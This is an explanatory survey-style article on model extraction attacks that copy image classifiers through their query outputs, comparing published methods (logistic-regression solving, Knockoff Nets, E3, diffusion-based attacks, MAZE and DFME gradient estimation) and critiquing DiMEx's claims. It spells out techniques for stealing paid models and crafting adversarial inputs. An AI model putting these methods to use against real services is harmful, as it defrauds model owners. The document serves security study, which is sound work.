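# Query-efficient model extraction and the reuse of queried samples

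## What model extraction is and why queries are scarce

Model extraction is an attack that copies a machine-learning model using its outputs. The attacker cannot see the model's parameters and can only send it inputs and read the outputs. The model under attack is called the victim, and the model that the attacker trains to imitate it is called the clone (also the substitute, surrogate or student). Each input the attacker sends to the victim is a query, and the query budget is the total number of queries the attacker may make.

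Suppose a company sells access to a classifier that sorts small colour photographs into ten classes, such as cats, ships and trucks. A customer uploads a picture, pays a fraction of a cent and receives a label. An attacker uploads a few thousand pictures, saves each one with its label and trains a network on the pairs. The attacker can then label pictures without paying the company.

Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019) tested a case like this in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, using CIFAR-10, a public collection of such photographs. The victim model labelled 95.75% of the test images correctly. The attacker had the victim's 50,000 training images without their labels, and queried the victim for the labels of a few.

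| Images the clone trains on | Accuracy after 250 queries | After 1,000 | After 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queried images only | 53.35% | 73.47% | 86.51% |
| Queried and unqueried images (MixMatch) | 87.98% | 90.63% | 93.29% |

MixMatch is a method for training a model on unlabeled images as well as labeled ones, using guessed labels for the unlabeled images. With MixMatch, 250 queries produced a better clone than 4,000 queries did without it. The gain came from images the attacker already had, so an attacker without such images cannot expect the same gain.

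Commercial services were vulnerable to extraction well before this experiment. In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) trained models in their own Amazon and BigML accounts, as stand-ins for other people's models, and then extracted them through the public interface. With between 650 and 4,013 queries, they made copies that agreed with the originals on every input tested.

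The simplest model that Tramèr and colleagues extract is a logistic regression. With d input features, it computes a probability p = σ(w·x + β), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)), w is a list of d weights and β is one more number. Inverting σ turns each returned probability into a linear equation, w·x + β = ln(p/(1 − p)). The model has d + 1 unknowns, so d + 1 queries that give linearly independent equations determine it completely. This took 41 queries on average over the datasets they tried. Neural networks are harder to solve algebraically, so the attacker trains a clone on the answers instead. For a small network with 2,225 unknown parameters, a clone trained on 2,225 queries agreed with the original on 98.68% of test inputs, and one trained on 11,125 queries agreed on 99.96%.

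### Soft and hard labels

The equation above needs the probability p. A soft label gives the probability of every class (cat 0.90, dog 0.08, and the rest spread over the other eight), while a hard label gives only the top class, "cat". A soft label also shows the victim's confidence and which class came second, so each query constrains the clone more tightly. When Tramèr and colleagues removed the probabilities, they still extracted models that matched their targets on over 99% of the input space, but some model types required up to 100 times as many queries.

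Services can also return something in between, such as the few highest probabilities. This seems to protect a model little. Jagielski and colleagues attacked an image classifier with 1,000 classes whose developers had trained it on a billion Instagram pictures. Clones trained on only the five highest probabilities came within 0.3 percentage points of clones trained on all 1,000, in each of four comparisons without extra training on unlabelled images.

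### What the attacker already has

The number of queries an attack needs depends heavily on the data the attacker starts with. Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues (2025), in *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good*, sorted 47 papers on stealing image classifiers by the attacker's data, among other criteria. At best, the attacker has some of the victim's own training data or fresh samples from the same source. Otherwise, the attacker can use public images, either of the same subject (such as other photographs of animals and vehicles, if the victim classifies those) or of something else. Oliynyk and colleagues found that images of the same subject are the least studied option, although they think it may be the most realistic one for image classifiers.

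In data-free extraction, the attacker has no real data resembling the victim's and must synthesise the inputs, usually with a generator, a neural network that turns random noise into images. The term is used loosely in practice. Oliynyk and colleagues count an attack as data-free whenever the clone trains on no real images, even if real images went into training the generator.

The argument for studying the data-free case is that valuable models tend to be trained on private data. *DisGUIDE* (Rosenthal, Enouen and colleagues, 2023) adds that an attacker who had the data could train a model and would have no need to steal one. This slightly overstates the case, because a strong model can be worth extracting even when the attacker has free labeled data. In the Instagram experiment, the attacker had public images with public labels, and the clone was still better when it learned from the victim's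 answers instead of those labels.

An attacker with no data needs far more queries, though. Rosenthal and colleagues note that three earlier data-free attacks, MAZE, DFME and DFMS, all used 20 million queries for their reported soft-label results on CIFAR-10, which is 5,000 times the largest number in the table above.

The attacker may also know or guess the victim's architecture, meaning the number, kind and arrangement of its layers. An attacker can build a clone without knowing the architecture, but knowing it helps the clone reproduce the victim's answers, according to earlier work that *Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction* (Foerster, Mullins and colleagues, 2024) discusses.

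### Theft, reconnaissance and two measures of success

Jagielski and colleagues separate two motives for model extraction. One is theft, where the attacker wants to use the service without paying for it. The other is reconnaissance, where the attacker wants a private copy to prepare a further attack, because many attacks work better, or only work, with full access to a model's parameters. For example, a spammer can test messages against a cloned filter until one gets through. Wang and Luan (2026), in *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era*, list recovering training data and making adversarial inputs (inputs altered slightly so that the model errs) among the attacks that extraction makes possible.

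Tramèr and colleagues used model extraction to reduce the number of queries needed to reconstruct training faces from a face-recognition model. An existing attack could reconstruct one recognisable face with about 20,600 queries, or all 40 people in the training set with some 800,000. They first extracted the model with 41,216 queries, then ran the attack on the clone without querying the original again. The reconstructed faces looked the same, and the attack needed about a twentieth of the queries.

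The two motives call for different measures. Over N test inputs x with correct labels y,

accuracy = (number of inputs where clone(x) = y) / N

fidelity = (number of inputs where clone(x) = victim(x)) / N.

A thief cares about accuracy, which is how often the clone is right, while the spammer cares about fidelity, which is how often the clone agrees with the victim, because a message that fools the clone is useless unless it also fools the victim. The two measures can differ on inputs the victim gets wrong. If the victim classifies 95 of 100 images correctly, a clone that gives all the same answers, including the five mistakes, has 100% fidelity and 95% accuracy. A clone that classifies all 100 correctly has 100% accuracy and 95% fidelity.

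High fidelity is the harder goal for a clone that learns from examples, because training depends on random starting weights, random data order and small irregularities in the hardware's arithmetic. Jagielski and colleagues measured the effect on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures, with an attacker who knew the training set and every setting. Agreement stopped at about 93.4% on test images and was only about 60% on random noise. The 93.4% figure is not a general limit, since their clones of a house-number classifier reached 97.61% fidelity. The drop on noise matters more for what follows, because a clone can agree with its victim on natural pictures and differ widely elsewhere.

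### Recovering the parameters themselves

Cryptanalytic extraction avoids this limit by solving for the victim's weights, much as the logistic regression above allowed. It works because a common type of network, built from ReLU units (which pass positive values and replace negative ones with zero), is linear in patches. By finding the inputs at which single units switch on or off, the attacker can work out the weights layer by layer. In 2020 cryptographers began to do this for deeper networks with access to the raw numerical outputs, and by 2026 they had completed the whole procedure on trained networks. For hard labels, Ito, Miura and Todo (2026), in *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery*, report what they believe to be the first complete extraction of trained deep networks. Their victims had four or six hidden layers of 16 units each and some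 14,000 parameters, and the attack took from about 5 billion to about 106 billion queries. The copies agreed with the victims on at least 98.4% of random Gaussian inputs. The attacker must also know the architecture and be able to submit any numbers as input, and the network must be fully connected and compute at high precision. So in 2026 exact recovery from hard labels works on networks far smaller than ordinary image classifiers, and it takes hundreds to thousands of times as many queries as the data-free attacks that train a clone. To determine the signs of the weights, Ito and colleagues reuse points they had already collected for an earlier step instead of making new queries, which is relevant to the data-free attacks as well.

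### Why queries are scarce

Training a clone closely resembles knowledge distillation, in which engineers train a small network (the student) to reproduce the outputs of a large one (the teacher). The engineers usually own the teacher, so they can inspect its parameters, query it as much as their computing resources allow, and often use its training data. Oliynyk and colleagues observe that some distillation methods carry over to extraction, namely those where the student sees only the outputs of a teacher that is already trained. But an attacker has a smaller query budget, so a method that needs tens of millions of answers may be practical for the teacher's owner and impractical for the attacker.

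The most obvious constraint is price. In 2016, Tramèr and colleagues recorded a minimum charge of $0.50 per 1,000 queries at Google and charges of $0.10 to $5 per 1,000 at BigML, depending on the subscription. Rosenthal and colleagues, citing that paper, put the cost of 20 million queries at up to $100,000, which matches BigML's highest rate. The same queries would have cost $2,000 at BigML's lowest rate and $10,000 at Google's minimum. The often-repeated $100,000 is therefore an upper figure based on ten-year-old prices, and it should not be taken as the cost of an attack today. The relative cost of two attacks on the same service is more likely to stay valid, because at any fixed price per query, an attack with 20 million queries costs 5,000 times as much as one with 4,000.

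Whether a query bill is too high depends on what the thief would otherwise pay. Rosenthal and colleagues judge that a bill of $100,000 defeats the purpose of stealing a model. Jagielski and colleagues cite a hardware cost of $61,000 for one training run of a Google model with 340 million parameters, but they add that finding a good design often costs more than the final run and that collecting the training data is also expensive. A theft that costs $2,000 could easily be worthwhile. A customer with enough pictures to label also gains from extraction when it costs less than the queries it replaces.

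Time also limits the number of queries an attacker can make. Tramèr and colleagues waited about 100 milliseconds for each answer from Amazon and about 500 from BigML. At those speeds, 20 million queries sent one after another would take 23 days at Amazon and almost 116 at BigML. Sending many inputs in one request shortens this considerably, at least when the attacker can choose them in advance. An attacker who uses previous answers to choose each batch has to wait for those answers first.

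Providers can deliberately tighten the limit on queries. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) names rate limits and cost as the usual reasons an attacker's budget is finite. Providers may also monitor queries for suspicious patterns and alter their answers or restrict access. A longer attack gives them more queries to examine, and an attacker who loses the account partway through keeps only the answers already collected. An attacker doing reconnaissance may care more about this risk than about the cost.

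### Forgetting and replay

Because queries are scarce, an attacker has good reason to train on each answer more than once. Data-free extraction adds a second reason. The generator keeps changing during the attack, so later images may look quite unlike the early ones, and the clone risks catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier learning when a network trains on data from a new distribution. Rosenthal and colleagues cite Kirkpatrick and colleagues (2017) on this problem. They bring it to model extraction from the field of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and reward.

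Experience replay comes from the same branch, and Rosenthal and colleagues credit it to work by Lin from 1992. It continues training a model on stored earlier samples mixed with new ones. In extraction, the replay buffer stores queried inputs and the victim model's outputs, so training on a replayed batch uses computing time but no additional queries.

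## Collecting a set of answers first and training on it repeatedly

The simplest way to reuse queries is to finish querying before training starts. The attacker chooses a set of inputs, sends each one to the victim once, stores the answers and trains the clone on the stored pairs for many epochs, or passes through the whole set. With 5,000 queries and 100 epochs, the clone trains on 500,000 examples, counting repeats, but the attacker sends only 5,000 queries.

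With soft labels, training usually minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another, averaged over the stored inputs:

loss = (1/N) Σᵢ KL(victim(xᵢ) ‖ clone(xᵢ)), where KL(p ‖ q) = Σⱼ pⱼ ln(pⱼ/qⱼ).

The loss is zero when the clone's probabilities match the victim's on every stored input. With hard labels, p is 1 for the victim's chosen class and 0 for the others, so each term reduces to −ln q, where q is the clone's probability for that class.

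Every epoch covers all the stored pairs, which avoids the forgetting that a changing stream of inputs can cause. Storage is rarely an obstacle, since 100,000 uncompressed CIFAR-10 images take up about 307 megabytes. However, the attacker has to choose the inputs before knowing where the clone will go wrong. Some attacks reduce this problem by querying in a few large rounds and retraining on all the collected pairs after each round.

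### Growing a set from a few examples

Jacobian-based dataset augmentation, which Papernot and colleagues published in 2017, works in rounds of this kind. The attacker starts with a few real examples from the victim's domain, has the victim label them and trains a first clone. Each stored input x with label y then produces a new input x′. Kariyappa, Prakash and Qureshi, in *MAZE*, give the formula as

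x′ = x + λ · sign(∇ₓ L(clone(x), y)).

Here L is the clone's loss on x, and the gradient ∇ₓL shows, for each pixel, whether a higher value would raise or lower that loss. The sign function keeps only the direction, so every pixel moves up or down by the same small step λ. The clone usually gives the label y a lower probability on the new image, and querying the victim shows whether it still labels the image y. The attacker computes the gradient on the clone, so the only query needed is the one that labels x′. If every stored input produces one new input per round, 100 examples become 6,400 after six rounds, for 6,400 queries in total.

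Kariyappa and colleagues found that this works well on simple data such as handwritten digits and poorly on harder data. The clones reached 0.13 to 0.69 times the victim's accuracy, with 0.13 on traffic signs and 0.18 on house numbers. A likely reason is that small steps from a few starting images never lead far from those images. However, Kariyappa and colleagues were promoting a rival attack, and Papernot's group had a different goal. According to Oliynyk and colleagues, the group stole a model to craft adversarial examples on the copy and use them against the original.

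### Querying with public images

In Knockoff Nets, an attack by Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz (2019), an attacker without any starting examples uses public images instead. The images do not have to show the classes that the victim recognises, because the victim returns an answer for any image.

Kariyappa and colleagues report that this attack produced clones with 0.52 to 0.97 times the victim's accuracy, depending on the public images used. Elsewhere in the paper, they report a result below that range: a clone of a clothing classifier reached only 0.41 times the victim's accuracy when they used images of handwritten digits. Digits contain few of the shapes and textures that separate a coat from a shirt, so the victim's answers on them reveal little about how it tells the two apart.

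*Beyond Labeling Oracles* (Shafran, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the problem with a classifier that divides a plane along the line y = αx. Only the stretch where x is between 20 and 80 matters for the task. If the same line continues outside that stretch, two points anywhere determine α. If the boundary changes direction once on each side, the attacker has to find five numbers and needs at least six points. With two changes on each side, the attacker has to find nine numbers and needs ten points. The part that matters is equally simple in all three cases, but the attacker needs the extra queries because they don't know where that part begins and ends.

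They tested the same idea on real models by building a hybrid victim. The hybrid returns the original model's answer when that model is confident about an input, and otherwise returns the answer of a second model with unrelated decision boundaries. Unfamiliar images therefore reveal little about the original model. They concluded that access to data from the victim's own distribution affects success more than the method for choosing queries does.

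Shafran and colleagues also argue that an attacker who has such data is mostly using the victim as a labelling service. They estimate that labelling all 60,000 CIFAR-10 pictures would cost $2,000 with Google and $2,400 with Amazon. Compared with Amazon's price, an attack with 3,000 suitable pictures pays off if each answer costs less than $0.80, while a data-free attack with 20 million queries pays off only if each answer costs less than $0.00012. They therefore think that the practical threat is often exaggerated. The victim could still be a cheap labelling service, though, since Amazon's price comes to four cents per picture and the highest price that Tramèr and colleagues recorded in 2016 was half a cent per query.

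### Choosing which images to query

A public collection can contain over a million images, far more than most attackers can afford to query. Active learning is a family of methods for choosing which examples to label. In extraction it usually runs as a loop:

1. Query a small random selection of images and train a first clone on the answers.
2. Score the remaining images by how much an answer is likely to teach the clone.
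3. Query the images with the highest scores and add the answers to the store.
4. Retrain the clone on the whole store and return to step 2 until the budget runs out.

One common score is uncertainty, measured by the entropy of the clone's prediction, H = −Σⱼ qⱼ ln qⱼ. For two classes, a prediction of 0.99 and 0.01 has an entropy of 0.06, and a prediction of 0.5 and 0.5 has the highest possible entropy, 0.69. The score depends only on the clone's predictions, so the attacker can score the whole collection without querying the target model.

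Uncertainty alone can select many near-duplicates, because a clone that is unsure about one picture of a deer is probably unsure about the next. Many methods therefore also aim for diversity. Gong, Chen and colleagues, in *INVERSENET*, use a core-set method, which repeatedly adds the image that is farthest from everything already chosen:

next x = the x in the pool that maximises min ‖x − x′‖₁ over all chosen x′,

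where ‖x − x′‖₁ is the sum of the differences between corresponding pixels. This rule uses no answers at all, so the attacker can choose the full set before the first query.

ActiveThief, by Pal and colleagues (2020), applies active learning to a public dataset in this way. One weakness is that the scores depend on a single clone, which is unreliable in the early rounds. Jindal, Goyal and colleagues (2024), in *Army of Thieves*, argue that a single clone may select poor samples, so they train several. They query the images the group is uncertain about, and add those it is confident about to the training set without querying them.

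MARICH, by Karmakar and Basu (2023), also selects representative images from a public pool over several rounds. Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient and Effective Model Extraction*, ran it against an attack of their own, E3, which makes the selection in a single pass and needs only the names of the classes. A language model turns each ImageNet class name and each of the victim's class names into a list of numbers. An ImageNet class gets a score equal to its summed similarity to the victim's classes, and E3 draws more images from classes with higher scores. Against a CIFAR-10 victim with 94.97% accuracy, they obtained these results:

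| Attack | Images queried | Queries | Clone accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knockoff Nets | From the victim's distribution | 50,000 | 91.56% |
| E3 | From the victim's distribution | 50,000 | 95.48% |
| MARICH | Public | 100,000 | 90.66% |
| E3 | Public (ImageNet) | 100,000 | 94.37% |

E3 beat MARICH by 3.7 percentage points in less than half the running time. Little of this advantage seems to come from the choice of images. When Zhu and colleagues replaced the class-name selection with random ImageNet images, accuracy fell by only 0.37 points, and when they used CIFAR-100 as the pool, it fell by 1.22. The rest of the advantage probably comes from how E3 trains on the answers.

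The table fits part of Shafran and colleagues' claims. With E3, 50,000 images from the victim's distribution gave a better clone than 100,000 public ones. But the public images came within about a point, which is closer than one would expect from their argument. CIFAR-10 is a favourable case because its classes are animals and vehicles, and ImageNet contains many pictures of both. An attacker copying a classifier of tissue samples could not expect the same result from the same pool.

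### Getting more from each stored answer

Zhu and colleagues observed that when the clone trains repeatedly on exactly the images that the victim answered, its loss quickly drops close to zero. The clone then matches the stored answers almost perfectly, so it learns little from further epochs.

Their remedy is to change the clone's copy of the image and keep the victim's answer. In the first stage of training, they crop a random part of each 32×32 picture, rescale it to 24×24, and train the clone to reproduce the answer that the victim gave for the whole picture. The crop differs from epoch to epoch, so a stored answer keeps producing a training signal, and the smaller pictures also take less computing time. The last epochs use the full pictures. With 50,000 images from the victim's distribution, this raised accuracy from 94.11% to 95.48%. With public images, accuracy rose by only 0.14 points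 on CIFAR-10 and fell from 74.94% to 72.31% on CIFAR-100.

A second technique makes better use of soft labels. Victims are often overconfident, which leaves the probabilities of the lower classes too small to affect the loss much. Knowledge distillation handles this with a temperature τ. The teacher's raw scores z, which a function called softmax turns into probabilities, are first divided by τ, and a high τ brings the probabilities closer together. An attacker receives the probabilities p and not the scores, but ln pⱼ equals zⱼ minus a constant that is the same for all classes, and softmax ignores such constants. Therefore

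softmax(ln p / τ) = softmax(z / τ),

and the attacker can soften the answers after receiving them. For example, probabilities of 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02 become about 0.41, 0.32 and 0.28 at τ = 10. Zhu and colleagues found that higher temperatures sped up training and improved the final clone, with little further change above 10. The technique does nothing for hard labels, which contain no lower probabilities to bring out.

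In the test with 50,000 images from the victim's distribution, E3 scored 3.9 points higher than Knockoff Nets with the same budget and the same kind of images. This gain required no extra queries and was larger than the one Zhu and colleagues got from choosing the images more carefully.

### Training on images that were never queried

An attacker can also train the clone on images they never sent to the target model, which is called semi-supervised extraction. MixMatch, the method that Jagielski and colleagues used, runs the clone on several altered copies of an unqueried image, averages the predictions and sharpens the average into a guessed label. It then blends guessed and queried examples for training. Although the guesses are often wrong at first, they train the clone to give the same prediction for altered copies of the same picture, which teaches it something about which pictures belong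 together.

The benefit shrinks as the number of real answers grows. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, it fell from 34.6 points at 250 queries to 6.8 points at 4,000. The unqueried images in that experiment came from the victim's own training set. With public images of other subjects, the gain would probably be smaller, because many guessed labels would name classes that do not appear in the picture.

The confident images in *Army of Thieves* are a simpler version of the same idea. The risk is that if the clones agree on a wrong label, it enters the training set and the victim never corrects it.

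### Making the set with a generator

If no suitable images exist, the attacker can produce them. Most data-free attacks train a generator during the attack and change its output continually, but an attacker can also finish generating before the clone's main training begins. In *Efficient Model Extraction by Data Set Stealing, Balancing, and Filtering*, Yang, Wu and Zhang (2023) first steal a data set with the help of a generator and then train the clone on it. They clean up the set by balancing and filtering it.

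Gong and colleagues reconstruct typical training images from the victim's answers. They first train a clone on a core-set of public images, then find the images it classifies most confidently. They query the victim with those they haven't already queried, and train a second network to turn an answer back into the image that produced it. For a victim with five classes, feeding this network (0, 1, 0, 0, 0) gives an average-looking image of the second class. They vary these numbers, crop and rotate the results to get more images, and have the victim label them. They then train the clone on the new set.

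Diffusion models make much of this work unnecessary. A diffusion model generates images by starting from random noise and removing it in steps, often guided by a text description. Stable Diffusion and similar models can draw most everyday objects without using the victim model. In *Towards Few-Call Model Stealing via Active Self-Paced Knowledge Distillation*, Hondru and Ionescu (2023) used diffusion models to copy classifiers with few queries, and considered both soft and hard labels.

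Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Explore the Vulnerability of Black Box Models via Diffusion Models*, first generate 200,000 pictures per data set with one prompt for each class, such as "a photo of a church". They then train the clone on these pictures, using the class in the prompt as the label. Finally, they query the victim once for each picture in a small selection, store the hard labels and continue training the clone on them.

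On CIFAR-10, the clone trained by Shi and colleagues reached 81.51% accuracy after 5,000 queries to a victim with 93.92% accuracy. DisGUIDE, the data-free attack by Rosenthal and colleagues, reached 12.57% with the same budget, where random guessing would give 10%. However, Shi and colleagues' clone already had 80.6% accuracy before the first query. On these numbers, the 5,000 hard labels added about one point, and almost all of the lead over DisGUIDE came from pretraining on images unrelated to the victim. A fairer comparison would start DisGUIDE's clone from the same pretrained weights.

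The paper is not entirely consistent about the result. One passage gives 87% for 5,000 queries, but another gives 84.22% for 10,000, so the lower figure of 81.51% is more plausible. The victim's answers also contributed more in other settings:

- With soft labels, 5,000 queries gave 88.8% on CIFAR-10, about eight points above the clone that had made no queries.
- On CIFAR-100, 150,000 queries with hard labels raised accuracy from 45.5% to 60.51%.
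- Without the generated pictures as a first training stage, 5,000 hard labels on CIFAR-10 gave only 47.9%.

The last figure can be compared with the 86.51% that Jagielski and colleagues reached with 4,000 queries and no extra images. They queried with the victim's training images, while Shi and colleagues used generated ones. The training methods also differed, so we can't attribute the gap to the images alone, but we would expect such a gap if the source of the inputs matters as much as Shafran and colleagues think.

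An attacker who only wants an accurate classifier doesn't care whether the accuracy comes from the victim or from Stable Diffusion, but one doing reconnaissance needs the victim's particular mistakes, which no image generator can supply. Shi and colleagues tested whether the clone shared those mistakes by making adversarial images on it and trying them on the CIFAR-10 victim. With 150,000 queries and a standard iterative method, 70.79% of the images fooled the victim when the clone had trained on hard labels, and 98.68% when it had trained on soft labels.

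This attack requires knowing the victim's class names and writing suitable prompts, which is easy for "church" but harder for a specialised product or a medical finding. *Stealix* (Zhuang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) makes the same criticism of diffusion-based attacks in general, because handwritten prompts limit automation and exclude attackers with little expertise. Its own attack improves the prompts automatically. A low query count also leaves out the work of generating 200,000 pictures, for which an attacker has to use computing time or pay an image service.

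### DiMEx and its claims

*DiMEx* (Thesia and Suthar, 2026) searches for useful pictures inside a diffusion model instead of describing them in words. The goal is to avoid what the paper calls the cold start, the first few thousand queries of an ordinary data-free attack, when the untrained generator produces only noise. Stable Diffusion produces recognisable pictures from the first query.

The model builds each picture from a latent vector, here a list of 4 × 64 × 64 = 16,384 numbers. Searching so many dimensions directly would take too many queries, so DiMEx searches a much smaller space and uses a fixed random matrix A to turn each point θ into a latent vector z = Aθ. Each round goes as follows:

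1. A statistical model of the earlier results (a Gaussian process) proposes a promising θ.
2. The attack adds small random changes to z = Aθ to get a cloud of nearby vectors, and Stable Diffusion turns each of them into a picture.
3. The victim labels the pictures, and the attacker stores the pairs.
4. The statistical model is updated with the entropy of the victim's answer at z.

High entropy means the victim's prediction is uncertain, so the search moves towards the victim's decision boundaries. When the query budget runs out, the clone trains on all the stored samples.

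Thesia and Suthar report agreement with the victim, which is the same as fidelity. The table gives their hard-label results on five data sets: house numbers (SVHN), CIFAR-10, traffic signs (GTSRB), larger pictures of objects (STL-10) and CIFAR-100. DFME is an earlier data-free attack that trains its generator from scratch.

| Data set | DiMEx, 2,000 queries | Knockoff Nets, 2,000 | DFME, 2,000 | DiMEx, 100,000 | Knockoff Nets, 100,000 | DFME, 100,000 |
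|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 52.1% | 45.2% | 35.6% | 92.4% | 91.2% | 94.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 41.5% | 35.4% | 25.1% | 83.1% | 79.2% | 85.2% |
| GTSRB | 55.4% | 42.1% | 38.2% | 96.1% | 96.8% | 97.2% |
| STL-10 | 45.2% | 41.5% | 12.4% | 80.8% | 81.2% | 79.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 20.0% | 15.0% | 5.0% | 59.4% | 55.0% | 40.0% |

DiMEx leads on every dataset at 2,000 queries, although a clone that agrees with its victim half the time is still of little use to an attacker. At 100,000 queries it leads only on CIFAR-100. This pattern is plausible because a head start helps most when the query budget is very small, but several of the paper's claims need qualification.

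Thesia and Suthar call DiMEx data-free because the attacker has no images from the victim's domain. But DiMEx uses Stable Diffusion, which was trained on a huge number of public pictures, including objects of the kinds the victims classify. DiMEx still qualifies under Oliynyk and colleagues' broad usage, since the clone trains on no real images. *Dual Student Networks for Data-Free Model Stealing* (2023) applies a much stricter standard, under which even a synthetic set of random shapes on coloured backgrounds "breaks the truly data-free setting". The headline lead of over 16 points on SVHN is over DFME, which starts with no knowledge of images. Knockoff Nets is the closer comparison because it also uses public pictures. DiMEx's lead over Knockoff Nets at 2,000 queries is 6.9 points on SVHN and between 3.7 and 13.3 points across the five data sets.

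The new part of DiMEx appears to be its search through the latent space. The paper describes DiMEx as the first extraction attack to use latent diffusion models in this way, but Hondru and Ionescu had posted a diffusion-based attack in September 2023, and Shi and colleagues used Stable Diffusion in 2025.

Thesia and Suthar fine-tuned all their victims for each task from weights trained on ImageNet. Such a victim has already learned features for a wide range of natural pictures, so its answers to generated pictures may be more informative than those of a victim trained only on house numbers. Thesia and Suthar cite Raj and colleagues (2025), who found that classifiers fine-tuned from large pretrained models are easier to steal. Oliynyk and colleagues point out that the attacker can also benefit from starting the clone with weights pretrained on data similar to the victim's. Thesia and Suthar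 do not state what weights their clones started from. Results for victims trained from scratch would show how much DiMEx depends on the victim's pretraining.

The search maximises the entropy of the victim's answer, but the experiments assume a victim that returns only the top class. A hard label puts probability 1 on one class, so its entropy is −1 × ln 1 = 0 for every picture, and the search has nothing to maximise. The attacker could estimate uncertainty from how often the label changes among similar pictures, but the published algorithm computes the entropy at the single point z. This would also take one more query per round than the algorithm includes, because it sends the victim only the changed copies and never z itself.

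With soft labels, the objective works as described, and agreement on SVHN at 2,000 queries rises to 65.4%. The abstract reports the hard-label figure of 52.1%, but it is unclear what guided the search that produced it. If nothing did, the result reflects the quality of Stable Diffusion's images rather than the search. A run with random latent vectors would settle this, but the comparison does not include one.

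Thesia and Suthar's numbers for DFME, one of their baselines, are hard to reconcile with those in other papers. For CIFAR-10, they report 25.1% agreement after 2,000 queries with hard labels, while Shi and colleagues measured 10.51% accuracy after 5,000. At 100,000 queries, Thesia and Suthar report 85.2% agreement, while Zhu and colleagues reached 40.61% accuracy with 20 million. Agreement and accuracy can differ by no more than the victim's error rate, which was about 5% to 6% in the other two papers, so the choice of measure is unlikely to explain gaps this large. The ImageNet weights may explain some of the difference, and the implementations of DFME may explain the rest. Until someone runs these attacks on the same victims, the lead over DFME is weak evidence for DiMEx.

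## Generating queries without any data

An attacker with no suitable images and no pretrained image model can train a generator during the attack. Its first images are noise, so the attacker needs a signal for improving them. The early attacks get this signal by querying the victim, while most later ones get it from the clone, which takes only computing time.

Querying the victim with noise is simpler than using a generator, and it works surprisingly well on an easy task. In *Data-Free Model Extraction*, Truong, Walls and colleagues (2020) queried a house-number classifier with random inputs and got a clone that classified over 84% of the real test images correctly. Kariyappa and colleagues used a different kind of noise and reached about 52% on the same data set. On CIFAR-10 they got 10%, no better than guessing, so harder tasks apparently need better-chosen inputs.

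### The generator and the clone

Kariyappa's group and Truong's group worked at the same time on two attacks, MAZE and DFME, that share a basic loop. The attacker feeds a list of random numbers z into the generator G, which turns it into an image x = G(z). The victim and the clone both classify x, and the attacker uses the two answers to update one of the networks:

- In the generator phase, the attacker adjusts the generator so that the clone's answers to its images differ more from the victim's.
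- In the clone phase, the attacker generates fresh images and adjusts the clone so that its answers come closer to the victim's.

The phases alternate until the query budget runs out. MAZE measures the difference with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, so its two losses are the same number with opposite signs:

clone loss = KL(victim(x) ‖ clone(x))

generator loss = −KL(victim(x) ‖ clone(x)).

Suppose the victim gives an image a probability of 0.9 for "cat" and 0.1 for "dog". If the clone gives 0.5 and 0.5, the divergence is 0.37, and if it gives 0.1 and 0.9, the divergence is 1.76. Training the generator on this disagreement loss steers it towards images where the clone's predictions are further from the victim's.

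The loop resembles a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which a generator learns to produce images that a second network cannot tell from real ones. The real images in a GAN are a fixed target, but Truong and colleagues point out that the target moves in model extraction, because the clone keeps improving on the images where it used to disagree with the victim. The generated images also don't have to be recognizable. Rosenthal and colleagues found that the images from their attack, DisGUIDE, did not visibly resemble the victim's training images.

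DFME measures disagreement differently. As the clone approaches the victim, the gradient of the Kullback–Leibler divergence shrinks towards zero, which slows the generator's training. Truong and colleagues therefore compare logits, the raw scores before softmax, and add up the absolute differences:

loss = Σⱼ |vⱼ − sⱼ|,

where vⱼ and sⱼ are the victim's and the clone's logits for class j. The slope of an absolute value stays the same however small the difference becomes, so the signal fades less as the clone improves.

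The victim returns probabilities, so the attacker has to recover its logits first. As in E3, the attacker takes the logarithm of each probability, and DFME subtracts the mean of these logarithms to remove the constant that all classes share. For probabilities of 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02, the logarithms are −0.11, −2.53 and −3.91, their mean is −2.18, and the recovered logits are 2.08, −0.34 and −1.73. The recovered logits are exact only if the victim's true logits average zero. In the three architectures that Truong and colleagues checked, the average was within 0.00002 of zero, while uncorrected logarithms were off by about 4 to 5.

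### Estimating the victim's hidden gradient

The clone phase is ordinary training. The victim's answer does not depend on the clone's parameters, so the attacker can treat it as a fixed label. The generator phase is harder, because a change to the generator changes the image, which changes both answers. By the chain rule,

∂L/∂θ = ∂L/∂x × ∂x/∂θ,

where L is the generator loss and θ stands for the generator's parameters. The attacker owns the generator and can compute the second factor. The first factor depends on how the victim's answer responds to each pixel, and the attacker cannot see inside the victim to find out.

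MAZE and DFME both estimate this factor by forward differences, a zeroth-order method, meaning one that uses a function's values and never its derivatives. The attacker queries the victim with x, moves x a tiny distance in a random direction, queries again and calculates how much L has changed. With m random directions u₁ to uₘ, the estimate is

estimated gradient = (1/m) Σᵢ d · [L(x + εuᵢ) − L(x)] / ε · uᵢ.

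Here d is the number of values in the image, which is 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 for CIFAR-10. Each uᵢ has length 1, and the step ε is 0.001 in both papers. The change in L divided by ε is the slope of L along uᵢ. Averaging the product of this slope and uᵢ over all possible directions would give the true gradient divided by d, and the factor d corrects for that.

The estimate is therefore about right on average but very rough individually. With one direction, its cosine similarity to the true gradient (1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle) is typically about 1/√3,072, or 0.02. Ten directions raise this to about 0.06. Measuring the slope for every pixel separately would give a much better estimate, but it would take 3,072 extra queries per image. Doing the same for the generator's parameters would take even more queries, because there are millions of them, so both attacks estimate the gradient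 only with respect to the image and then use ordinary backpropagation through the generator.

Some services accept only pixel values within a fixed range, and a random step could leave that range. In DFME, Truong and colleagues therefore apply the step to the inputs of the generator's last function, a hyperbolic tangent, which always returns values between −1 and 1.

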